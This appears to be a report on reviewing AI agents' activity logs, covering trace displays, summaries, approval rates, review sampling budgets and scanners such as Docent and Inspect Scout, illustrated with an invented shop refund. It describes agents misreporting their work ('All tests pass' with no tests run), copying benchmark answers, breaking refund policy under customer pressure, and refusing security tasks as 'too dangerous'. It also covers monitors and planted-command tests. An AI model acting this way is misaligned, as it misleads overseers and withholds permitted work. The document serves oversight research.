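| View | How it arranges the record | A question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Task timeline | Groups small operations under a readable heading, with details that open on request | What happened, and in what order? |
| Resource map | Groups files, accounts, packages and connections by type or sensitivity | Did the agent stay inside the project folder? |
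| Permission history | Lists the tool, account and approval behind each major step | Had anyone approved this? |
| Provenance inspector | Links a step to the instruction, web page or memory entry before it | What led the agent to do this? |
| Persistent change summary | Lists what remains, why it matters and what may need undoing | What do I have to clean up? |

Another 12 people tested AgentTrace against a chat-style summary with a simplified log, using three invented runs. In one run, the agent completed its task but left a network connection open and a scheduled task behind. Participants answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace and 61.3% with the comparison. On average, they found 3.8 of 5 risky actions with AgentTrace and 2.1 with the comparison, and their clean-up plans scored 3.4 and 1.6 out of 4. A typical plan with the summary was "I would uninstall it", while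 participants using AgentTrace more often named the settings file or scheduled task that needed attention.

These results probably overstate the benefit. The test used only a mock-up. Every participant saw the same three runs in both displays, so they could carry answers from one to the other, although Peng and Li varied the order. The questions covered settings, connections and lasting changes, which AgentTrace displays prominently. AgentTrace could also mark risky actions visually, which makes them easier to find.

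Participants' self-rated "calibrated trust" rose from 3.3 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale, but the study didn't check whether they trusted sound runs and doubted unsound ones.

Participants found the timeline, permission history and persistent change summary most useful, but some had trouble with the provenance inspector. That is a problem for the shop because, in this design, the inspector would show the link between the $80 payment and the old memory entry. The shop would do better to display the entry beside the payment, where a supervisor will see it without opening another view.

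### Finding facts and judging the work

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison, because both displays contained the same kinds of information. AgentGUI shows a run at four levels of detail: a feed of events separated by type, a timeline of how long each part took, the commands with their output, and a technical log of each model call. Eight people used AgentGUI and the agent's standard dashboard to answer questions about what the agent had done, such as which files it had produced. They averaged 90 seconds per question and 93% correct with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. One low score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The questions included guidance on where to look, so the test didn't measure whether people could find the information on their own.

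A newer comparison had a similar result. On ten questions about traces from real sessions, *From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports 95% accuracy with its visual display of programming runs and 76% with the agent's own log.

Better access to facts doesn't guarantee a better judgement. A supervisor could correctly report that the agent read a $100 limit at step 6 and still approve the refund, because the trace doesn't show that the limit is out of date.

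*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that divides its work into steps and pauses after each one. At each pause, the user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells it affects. They can then ask a question, change that step alone, or create a second version of the work to compare with the first.

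Sabouri and colleagues had sixteen people do one task with Pista and another with the same agent without these features. When asked to explain what the agent had done, participants gave an average of 4.38 relevant points with Pista and 2.94 without it. They also noticed slightly more problems per session with Pista (2.12 against 1.75), but the finished spreadsheets were little better, meeting 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% without. The table lists this result with the others.

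| Display | People | Finding or explaining facts | Getting the work right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace | 12 | 84.7% against 61.3% correct | Not measured |
| AgentGUI | 8 | 93% against 80% correct | Not measured |
| Pista | 16 | 4.38 against 2.94 points per explanation | 53% against 50% of requirements met |
| HANSEL | 14 | Not measured | 46 against 42 of 56 answers correct |

All four studies are small and used different tasks, so the columns allow only a rough comparison. But the larger gains are all in the facts column, probably because a display of the trace helps people answer only questions whose answers are in the trace. To judge a spreadsheet, people also need a clear idea of what it should contain, just as they need the current policy to judge the refund. A view meant to support judgement should therefore bring in the standard from outside the trace and show it next to the action.

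Pista also affected how carefully people checked. One participant trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues argue that this trust is well founded because it comes from watching the work, but they didn't test whether people trusted correct steps more than faulty ones.

### Timeline or list of changes

A list of changes is the quickest way to learn a run's lasting effects. In the kettle example, the list has four items: the payment, the order's new status, the new memory entry and the closed case. But it omits the sequence of events and any action the agent later reversed. If the agent had refunded the wrong order, noticed the mistake and taken the money back, the list might look the same as if the mistake had never happened.

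*ARE* (2025), which describes Meta's system for testing agents in simulated apps, offers a compromise. The system separates actions that only read information from those that change something, and checks the sequence of changes. Its developers found these sequences easier for people to interpret than a comparison of the state before and after, at least in their simulated phone, but they give no measurements for this. Showing only the actions that change something would cut the kettle run from twelve steps to four.

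But the eight missing steps would include step 6, in which the agent read the $100 rule. ARE can ignore reading because it already has a record of the correct changes, and an agent may find the necessary information in several ways. A supervisor has no such record, so the shop should list the agent's changes in order and, under each one, show the information the agent had read and apparently used.

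The size of each item matters too. An early version of Pista highlighted every cell that a step had changed, which participants found overwhelming. The later version shows the formula behind the change. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks one formula and the range it covers. Sabouri and colleagues call this a "semantic diff", a list of changes grouped by the operation that caused them. The shop could do the same for a whole month by showing the $100 rule once, with every refund that relied on it listed underneath.

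### Saved copy or live page

HANSEL's live pages let people correct a search or open a product listing, which they can't do with a screenshot. Participants rated this direct interaction 4.64 out of 5, compared with 3.14 for ordinary source links.

A live page may have changed since the run. If an agent chose the cheapest apartment on Monday and the owner raised the rent on Tuesday, a reviewer who opened the live page on Wednesday could conclude that the agent had made a mistake. A saved copy shows what the agent saw, while the live page shows whether the answer still holds. A view needs to clearly label and date both.

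For the refund, the event record already includes the memory entry's wording, so the supervisor needs only a saved copy of the policy that applied that day. A link to the current policy is also useful, but it can't replace the saved copy because the shop might change the limit again before anyone reviews the case.

Restoring a live page can also repeat an action that changes something, which opening a saved copy doesn't do. HANSEL replays clicks to recover a search, which is harmless on a property site. If a viewer replayed the click that issued a refund, the customer could receive a second $80. The viewer should replay only actions known to be safe and use saved copies for everything else.

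### During the run or afterwards

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. The HANSEL researchers start from the opposite concern. People hand work to an agent to save attention, and an agent that stops at every step uses up the attention they meant to save.

The Pista study doesn't settle this disagreement. Its comparison agent made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary. People understood more with Pista, but they might have understood just as much from a good display of the same formulas after the run. To find out, a study would have to offer the same information to one group during the run and to another afterwards.

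Until someone runs that study, the shop can decide whether to review an action before or after it happens by how hard it is to undo. A wrong memory entry is easy to correct the next morning if no other run has used it, but money is hard to recover from a customer. So the agent should stop before a payment that needs approval and leave most other steps for later review.

Pista's rule for pausing is a sensible guide to how often to interrupt supervisors. Pista pauses when the agent changes data or calculations, or makes a choice that later steps depend on, and it groups the small operations in between. In the kettle run, looking up the customer's account wouldn't cause a pause, but choosing a refund rule might. The pause screen should show the same information as the later review, so supervisors have only one layout to learn.

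### How a summary can hide an error

People who review traces often want a short overview with access to the details. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said this when they tried three summary designs, called Flowchart, Citation and Specification. A language model usually writes the overview, either the agent itself or a second model that reads the trace, and many readers will see only the overview.

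Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much agents' closing reports leave out. In 5,115 programming sessions, the reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Omission alone isn't a fault, because a report that mentioned every action would be useless. The risk is that the remaining claims lead the reader to false assumptions.

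In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such action. Reports also tended to match the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed further from it. This measurement compared only the types and order of actions, so it doesn't show that those reports were false. It does suggest that a report may be least useful as a guide to the agent's steps when the agent departed from its plan.

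A second model that summarises the trace can introduce an error simply by shortening it. Here is how that could happen to step 6 of the kettle run:

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Trace | Searched memory for refund rules. Read "Refunds up to $100 need no approval." |
| Step heading | Looked up the refund rule |
| Run summary | Checked the policy and refunded $80 |

Each line plausibly shortens the one above it, but the last describes a check that never happened. The step heading omits that the rule came from memory, and the run summary then fills in the most likely source, the policy itself. A supervisor who reads "checked the policy" has no reason to open step 6.

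One remedy is to make every statement in a summary point to the part of the trace that supports it. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) break the user's request into separate requirements. For each requirement, a model records whether the agent behaved as if it had settled the matter and, separately, what evidence the trace contains. Ordinary software rejects entries without a valid pointer before a model writes the explanation. Human and AI judges found these explanations more faithful to the trace than ones a model wrote directly from it.

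The method would still have trouble with the kettle. It distinguishes the agent's own text from tool results. If the agent searches its memory with a tool, the $100 rule arrives as a tool result and counts as outside evidence, even though the agent wrote it in April. The method would show that the agent's behaviour matched the evidence, but it isn't designed to test whether the evidence is correct. The shop should label memory as a separate source and show the date of each entry.

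Checking a summary with another model is also risky. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared their automatic checker with a human reader on 99 claims, and the checker accepted 37 of the 63 that the human found unsupported by the log. These claims were harder than average because simple matching rules couldn't resolve them, but they are also the kind a team would want a second opinion on.

Ordinary software can produce the most important lines without a model by copying the amount, the source and the approval status from the record. If a model writes the rest, each claim about an action should link to that action, and each claim about a result should link to the step that checked it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking a result when the log contains no such check. "All tests pass" would then appear with a note that the agent hadn't run any tests.

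### One screen for the refund

The layout below applies these choices to the kettle run. The details are invented, and the brackets mark links.

```text
REFUND P-88213                                   NEEDS REVIEW
$80 for order K-5530 (kettle)         14 October 2026, 10:32

RULE THE AGENT READ            RULE IN FORCE THAT DAY
No approval up to $100         No approval up to $50
Source: agent memory           Source: refund policy, v7
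Stored: 3 April 2026           In force from: 1 July 2026
[step 6]                       [saved policy] [policy today]

APPROVAL       Required. None requested.
POLICY PAGE    Not opened during this run.

WHAT REMAINS                   STATUS WHEN LAST CHECKED
$80 paid to customer           Paid
Order marked as refunded       Unchanged
New memory entry               Active: "no approval needed"
Case closed                    Closed

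AGENT'S REPORT "Refunded under policy"
[4 changes]  [all 12 steps]  [other runs that read this rule]
```

The view shows the two limits side by side, each with its source and date, because the supervisor can see the mistake only by comparing them. As in the event record, "read" doesn't mean that the rule caused the payment.

No model needs to write text for this screen. Most of the lines come from the event record, the policy system and the payment system. The agent's report is quoted near the bottom, where the supervisor reads it after the facts that contradict it.

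The warning at the top appears because the payment was above the limit in force and nobody had approved it. If the policy system doesn't respond, the screen should display "policy not checked", because a supervisor could take a blank space to mean that everything was in order. A $30 refund based on the same memory entry needs a different message, because the payment can stand but someone still has to correct the entry.

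The line about the policy page takes some preparation, because software can report a missing step only if someone has given it a list of expected steps. For refunds, the list could include checking the policy, looking at the photograph and searching for earlier refunds. The shop should add to the list when a review uncovers a new kind of mistake.

Some decisions require more than comparing two numbers. When a supervisor has to decide whether the kettle was cracked, the screen should show the customer's photograph at a readable size next to the agent's statement that it shows a crack. It shouldn't put a green tick beside the statement, because the supervisor might accept the tick without looking at the picture.

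## Getting the record read in daily use

The refund screen only helps if somebody opens it, and nothing in the kettle case prompts anyone to. The customer has the money, no error appeared, and the agent has closed the case. Most runs look just as finished, so a shop that reads its log only when something seems wrong will rarely read it.

### Why logs go unread

Logs usually go unread for one or more of five reasons. Each has a sign that a manager can look for.

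| Reason | Sign |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the job | When the manager asks who read last week's runs, each person names someone else |
| The reader has no question | The review notes contain only "looks fine", and the reader can't describe a bad run |
| There is too much to read | The unread pile grows every week, or the reader spends less time on each run as it grows |
| Nobody has set time aside | Reviews happen in quiet weeks and stop in busy ones |
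| Findings lead to nothing | The same problem turns up in several reviews, or people close warnings without giving a reason |

The shop can check some of this without asking anyone, because its content database records who opened each case and why. If, in October, supervisors opened only the cases that customers complained about, nobody is reviewing the rest, whatever the shop's written policy is.

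A long record is harder to review after a delay. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent working and review the run later. But nine complained about long or repetitive output, and one said that after missing the moment to check, "it's hard for me to go back". A supervisor who opens the kettle trace a month late has to relearn the case before judging it.

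A failure to act on a review's findings is harder to spot than a skipped review, because the review still takes place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in training environments, the simulated tasks in which the company's models practise. Automated monitors flagged environments that seemed faulty, and a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. By spring 2026 the problems were arriving faster than the company could fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer than they should have been. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A long queue probably encourages this mistake, since confirming a flag creates more work than dismissing it.

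### What a 97% approval rate shows

Many agents ask for permission before they act, and users' answers are some evidence of how closely they supervise the agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them.

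A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and judges it correctly | 99% | 10 of 10 |
| Refuses 30 harmless requests and approves the rest | 97% | 0 of 10 |
| Approves everything without reading | 100% | 0 of 10 |

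Approval rates alone can't show whether reviewers are paying attention; that requires knowing which requests were dangerous. If most requests are safe, a reviewer who decides every request correctly will approve more of them than one who refuses the safe requests and approves the dangerous ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

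This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The exact figures may not apply to ordinary work, because the testers' own files were not at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to who reached the fiftieth request, since people who click without reading get there sooner.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree about, so attention alone doesn't explain the gap. But users also see a plan only once, when changing course is still easy. The shop should ask its supervisors for few approvals, and only for decisions they might realistically reject, such as an $80 refund when the limit is $50.

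Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic's solution is auto mode, which uses an automated check to block risky actions and let the others through. It stopped 89% of the planted commands that the testers saw. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the study compared auto mode with testers clicking through requests, not with careful reviewers. The company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. As people answer fewer requests during a run, what they read afterwards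 matters more.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. A turn here is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
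| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead monitor the agent, intervening when needed. This is plausible, but the company gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them. Some of the change may also just be users adjusting the product to their preferences, since new users started with a default setting that required approval for every action.

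Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, users in the largest group (32%) were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The figures can't measure how many runs needed an interruption but didn't get one.

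People seem to be less involved when agents work on more complex tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A long task has too many steps to approve one at a time, so people who supervise it need some other way to notice when it is going wrong.

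### The dispute over Claude Code's file names

A person has to see what an agent is doing to interrupt it at the right moment. In February 2026, Claude Code users objected that a new display had made this harder. Sawers (2026) reports in *Claude Code hid file-access data* that earlier versions listed every file the agent read. Version 2.1.20, which Anthropic's release notes date to January 27, replaced the list with a count such as "Read 3 files" and moved the details behind a keyboard shortcut.

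On the forum Hacker News, users told Boris Cherny (bcherny), who heads Claude Code, why they wanted to see file names. One, a chief technology officer, said that files containing the word "payment" can belong to quite different parts of a business, and that seeing the file names in the first three seconds was enough to tell whether the agent was looking in the right place. Another said that the names had often prompted them to interrupt the agent and give it more context. Several asked what they were supposed to do with a number. Cherny recommended verbose mode, an optional and more detailed display, but users replied that they wanted only the names.

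Cherny explained that when Claude Code first came out, the agent could work alone for less than 30 seconds, and that it now often ran for minutes, hours or days. Showing every step of such a run would overwhelm people, particularly in the plain text window where many use the program. Anthropic's staff had tried the new display for over a month. He wrote that most users preferred it, but admitted that the company had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

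Before Cherny recommended verbose mode, Anthropic had changed it to show file names and search terms and moved the rest of the detail to a separate view. The old name confused people who remembered the longer output, and Cherny agreed that "we probably should have renamed it". On February 17 Anthropic also changed the standard display to show the current file or search under the summary line while the agent works on it. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the documentation for an unofficial add-on, the names disappear when the step ends, so someone who scrolls back later can't see them there.

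The file names were on users' machines throughout the dispute. Sawers describes claude-devtools, a tool one developer built to reconstruct the agent's file activity from logs that Claude Code was already saving there. Cherny was right that a long run needs a shorter display, but the users had the better argument about what to keep, because "Read 3 files" doesn't help anyone decide whether to step in. In the shop, "Read 1 memory entry" would be just as useless, but a supervisor who saw "Read refund rule from memory, stored April 3" might check the date.

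In another post, Cherny gave a related reason for hiding the model's reasoning text from the display, writing that "most people don't look at it". He also pointed to a setting that brings back summaries of it. Low readership is a fair reason to leave something off the main screen but a poor reason to leave it out of the log, since anyone investigating a failure may need it.

### Choosing which runs to read

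Nobody can read everything, so a team needs a rule for choosing. There are four common ones, and each misses something different.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review risky or irreversible actions | Known kinds of expensive mistake | Risks that nobody listed, and small errors that add up | Catches the $80 refund, but misses a $30 refund based on the same old rule |
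| Read a random sample | Common problems, including unexpected ones | Rare problems | Would probably miss a single bad refund |
| Read a short digest of every run | Unusual amounts, failures and gaps | Errors that look like success | "Refunded under policy" looks normal |
| Review disputed outcomes | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Mistakes that benefit the other person, or that nobody sees | The customer is happy with the $80 |

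Irreversibility is a good trigger for review because few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface are irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). The trigger should select the action rather than the whole run. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, about 55% of runs with 100 calls would contain at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), so a reader who opened every selected run would read about half the log. It is quicker to read only the irreversible action and the few steps that led to it.

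This kind of trigger can miss the source of a problem. The agent's April entry about the $100 limit was easy to reverse when written, and it did no harm until the policy changed. The shop should therefore also review any new memory entry that sets a rule or a permission. Anthropic's Claude Code team also divides its attention by risk. According to notes the programmer Simon Willison published in July 2026, the team still reviews critical changes by hand and relies increasingly on automated review for the product's outer layers.

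Random samples can reveal problems that nobody anticipated, so they are worth keeping even when triggers work well. But they offer little protection against rare events. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of transcripts afterwards, and it missed several serious incidents.

A digest is the quickest format to read, but it can reveal only what goes into it. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "focus view" for Claude Code that shows the user's last request, a one-line summary of the tools used with the size of any changes, and the agent's closing message. This is convenient for following a session, but the agent writes most of the text. A digest for the shop should draw on the event record instead, so that a supervisor can scan 50 refunds and see which one lacks an approval.

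Reading the record only when someone disputes an action takes the least effort, and the complaint usually supplies a clear question. But the record may have been deleted by then. According to Anthropic's settings documentation, Claude Code keeps session transcripts on a user's machine for 30 days by default, so the transcript would be gone if a customer questioned a card statement six weeks later.

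### A review budget

Reading 200 random runs may sound thorough, but the chance of finding a problem depends on how common it is. If a share p of all runs contains a serious problem, the chance that a random sample of n runs includes at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in one run out of 10,000, a sample of 200 runs has a 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, chance of including at least one affected run. A 95% chance requires ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 runs. The table assumes five minutes per run.

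| How common the problem is | Chance that 200 runs include one | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 87% | About 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

For the rarest problem, one person would have to read full-time for well over a year. The shop handled 212 refunds in October, and at that rate it would take almost 12 years to produce enough refund runs. The table's figures are also for a reader who recognises every problem, which Anthropic's testers didn't. A reader who notices half of them would need to read about 60,000 runs, which would take about 5,000 hours.

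The same formula applies when a sample turns up no problems. If the supervisor reads 200 random runs and finds nothing wrong, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of its runs contain a problem the supervisor would recognise. An agent with 10,000 runs a month could still have about 150 with such a problem.

A reviewer is more likely to find a serious problem in the same reading time if triggers select which runs to read. Suppose a larger company has 100,000 runs a month, ten of which contain a serious problem. Its software flags 1,000 runs for large payments and other warning signs, including six of the ten bad ones. A person who reads 200 of the flagged runs, chosen at random, has about a 74% chance of opening at least one bad run. Reading 200 runs chosen at random from the whole log takes the same 17 hours and gives a 2% chance.

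Reading all 1,000 flagged runs would take 83 hours and could uncover all six. The other four are among the 99,000 runs that no trigger flagged, where a person is unlikely to find them without a complaint or an automated search. These results depend heavily on the invented rate of six in ten, and a real company wouldn't know its own rate. It can roughly estimate it by checking how many of the problems it finds through complaints and random samples had also set off a trigger.

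### A weekly routine for a small team

The shop handles about 50 refunds a week, and reading them all at five minutes each would take over four hours. The routine below, which uses invented numbers, covers ten items in an hour instead.

| Part | What the shop decides |
|---|---|
| Reader | One named supervisor, with a named deputy for holidays |
| Trigger | Every refund above the limit (about four a week), every new memory entry that sets a rule (about one), and five refunds chosen at random |
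| Question | Which rule allowed this action, and was it in force that day? |
| Time limit | One hour every Monday: five minutes for each of the ten items, and ten minutes to check last week's actions |
| Action | Correct the problem, search for other runs that it affected, and give any remaining work to a named person with a date |

Software should pick the five random refunds, because people tend to choose cases that look interesting or quick. Over a year they add up to 260 runs, which gives a 93% chance of including a problem that affects one refund in 100. The chance is under 3% for a problem that affects one in 10,000, so the shop depends on its triggers to catch problems that rare.

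The shop handles customer complaints outside the hour because it has to answer them when they arrive. The supervisor should open the trace for each complaint and ask the same question about the rule.

If the hour runs out, the supervisor should write down how many items are left. One week's backlog may just mean a busy week, but after three weeks the shop has to change something. Reading faster would only hide the backlog, but the shop could allow more time, drop a trigger that never finds anything, or stop the agent from making the kind of payment that causes the most reviews.

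Each item needs a short written result, even when nothing is wrong. "Refund of $72, approved by Maria, policy v7" takes a few seconds to write and shows that the supervisor checked the rule. The supervisor should give a reason for dismissing a warning, and a second person should review the dismissed warnings once a month.

The shop can also test the routine by occasionally adding a made-up bad refund to the supervisor's list and marking it as a test in the underlying record. The supervisor should know that these tests happen, but not when. If the supervisor misses one, the shop should first check whether the screen showed the mistake clearly and whether five minutes was enough time to spot it.

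## Searching thousands of runs for problems

A supervisor with an hour a week can review about ten refunds. Software that researchers call a scanner can go through every run in the log and pick out the few that need a person's attention. A scanner may be a simple rule, such as a search for a phrase or an amount, or a language model that reads each trace and answers a question about it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used models to look for cheating in its tests of AI systems because it had too many transcripts for people to read. A scanner can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so most of the work is in deciding what it should look for and measuring how often it is wrong.

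### Seven steps and a low test score

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) turn the practices of several research groups into a procedure. Their example uses Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. The agents had scored lower than expected, so the team wanted to know whether the test was working.

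1. **Set the question.** The team asked whether anything other than a lack of skill could have lowered the scores. To answer that, they first wrote down what each agent had received, including its tools, instructions and limits.
2. **Gather and check the logs.** They removed empty and unfinished runs, checked that each model had the same number of runs on each test, and saved 1,247 transcripts in a fixed database.
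3. **Read some by hand.** In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined a step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway.
4. **Define what counts.** The broad question became a narrower one about whether the agents were refusing to do the tasks.
5. **Build a scanner.** A language model read each transcript and gave it one of four labels, from no refusal to complete refusal.
6. **Validate it.** A researcher labelled a quarter of the transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the scanner's.
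7. **Use the results.** The team counted refusals for each model, which also identified the runs worth repeating.

The third step changed the question in this case, though people are often tempted to skip it. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for odd runs, such as a success in suspiciously few steps or a failure on an easy task by an agent that solved harder ones. At the kettle shop, an odd run might be a refund that took four steps when most take twelve.

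The team's first scanner searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others because the models phrased them differently. The team replaced it with a language model, which in early trials sometimes carried on with the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript. They fixed this by rewriting the model's instructions. They also had it read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task.

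The scanner agreed almost perfectly with the hand labels on whether an agent had refused (an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 means no missed refusals and no false alarms). It chose the correct label out of four 99% of the time. The team then noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. They widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include this and tested the scanner again on the same hand-labelled transcripts. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but the second test is weaker evidence because the team had already used those transcripts to change the definition. The new definition is also debatable, since it counts an agent as refusing even if it gives up because the puzzle really is broken.

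### When the test is wrong and the agent is right

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that people draw three conclusions from a test score that the score alone can't support:

| Conclusion | What traces have shown |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the agent's ability | Some agents found the answers online and copied them. In another test, installing missing software raised the score by 10%. |
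| The ability carries over to real work | The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed one programming test. |
| A capable agent is safe to use | Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. |

They propose that an evaluator choose which of these conclusions to check, confirm that the logs contain what the check needs, and compare a scanner's labels with people's labels on runs that nobody used to refine the scanner. They also propose comparing how often a behaviour appears in successful and failed runs. If agents cheated only in runs that failed, for example, the cheating didn't inflate the score.

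Their main case is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and has to follow a written policy. Because a business needs an agent that succeeds every time, the usual score estimates the chance of succeeding in k attempts out of k:

pass^k = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(nᵢ, k)

Here T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of attempts at task i, cᵢ is the number that succeeded, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its score for k = 5 is C(6, 5) / C(8, 5) = 6/56, or about 11%.

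Two patterns in the results suggested that some tasks were faulty. On some, the agents' combined success rate was below 5%. On others, the more capable agents failed relatively more often, whereas they should fail relatively less often if a task is merely hard. Kirgis and colleagues gave two language models the traces of failed runs, the policy and the expected answers, and asked whether the test should have accepted the agent's work. They then checked every task themselves.

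Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a booking but not the cabin. In the other nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. An agent that followed the policy could fail these tasks. The score recorded only the failure, but the trace showed the policy and what the agent did.

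Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average score over five attempts across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The original figure was 48% below the corrected one, which Kirgis and colleagues describe as under-eliciting performance by nearly 50%. The two averages imply a score of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so almost no agent could pass them reliably.

The search started with low-scoring tasks, so removing them was bound to raise the average. The result depends on whether those tasks were faulty. The best evidence that they were comes from a team at Amazon, which had separately checked the same test and flagged 20 of the 25 tasks.

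In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same over five attempts, but the traces showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The scanner counted a case only if a rule clearly forbade the request, the customer pushed for it and the agent then granted it. The kettle refund wouldn't count, because the agent paid it under an old rule and not under pressure. The shop would need to know which had happened, since correcting a memory entry won't stop an agent from giving in to persistent customers.

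### Docent and Inspect Scout

Kirgis and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout, which UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, built with the company Meridian Labs. Scout can read logs from several monitoring products and from Claude Code, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*. Both tools cover the same basic tasks:

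| Task | Docent | Inspect Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A database query selects runs, and a model reads them | Filters select runs, and a model or a text pattern scans them |
| Group | A model sorts its findings into categories | The scanner's labels go into a table that the user can sort and count |
| Label | People or programs attach labels in a fixed format | People label a trace while viewing it, and Scout compares the labels with the scanner's |
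| Return to the source | The model's answer cites passages in the trace | The model's explanation links to numbered messages |

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes an example Docent search. A query selects 100 transcripts, and a model writes a sentence or two about the mistakes in each one. A second query collects the 100 summaries, and a model sorts them into five to ten categories. The user's programming agent writes the plan for these steps, and the user can inspect each query, prompt and result. Transluce no longer recommends the older search-and-cluster screen as the main way to use Docent.

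The queries deserve as much attention as the conclusions, because they determine what the model reads. By default, Docent gives the model the messages in a trace but not the metadata, the extra information stored alongside them. If the shop stored the policy in force and the approval status as metadata, a model reading the kettle trace wouldn't see either unless someone changed that setting, so it would have little chance of noticing the mistake.

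Transluce's *Docent Agent* explains that in a plan with several steps, each step can cite only the items it receives directly. The step that sorts the summaries can therefore cite a summary but not the trace behind it. If the summary of the kettle run says "checked the policy", the run may be sorted into the wrong category, and a supervisor has to follow two links to find out why.

Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two traces is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a real one. It recommends asking the model about each trace separately, then comparing the answers. To find out whether a new version of its agent checks the policy less often, the shop should have a scanner count policy checks in every run and then compare the totals.

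### Checking a model that reads traces

Precision is the share of a scanner's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Reviewers waste time on false flags when precision is low and miss problems when recall is low. Kirgis and colleagues used their own labels as the reference to measure both for the two models that looked for faulty airline tasks and for the Amazon team's labels.

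| Reader | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's team | 24 | 83% | 80% |

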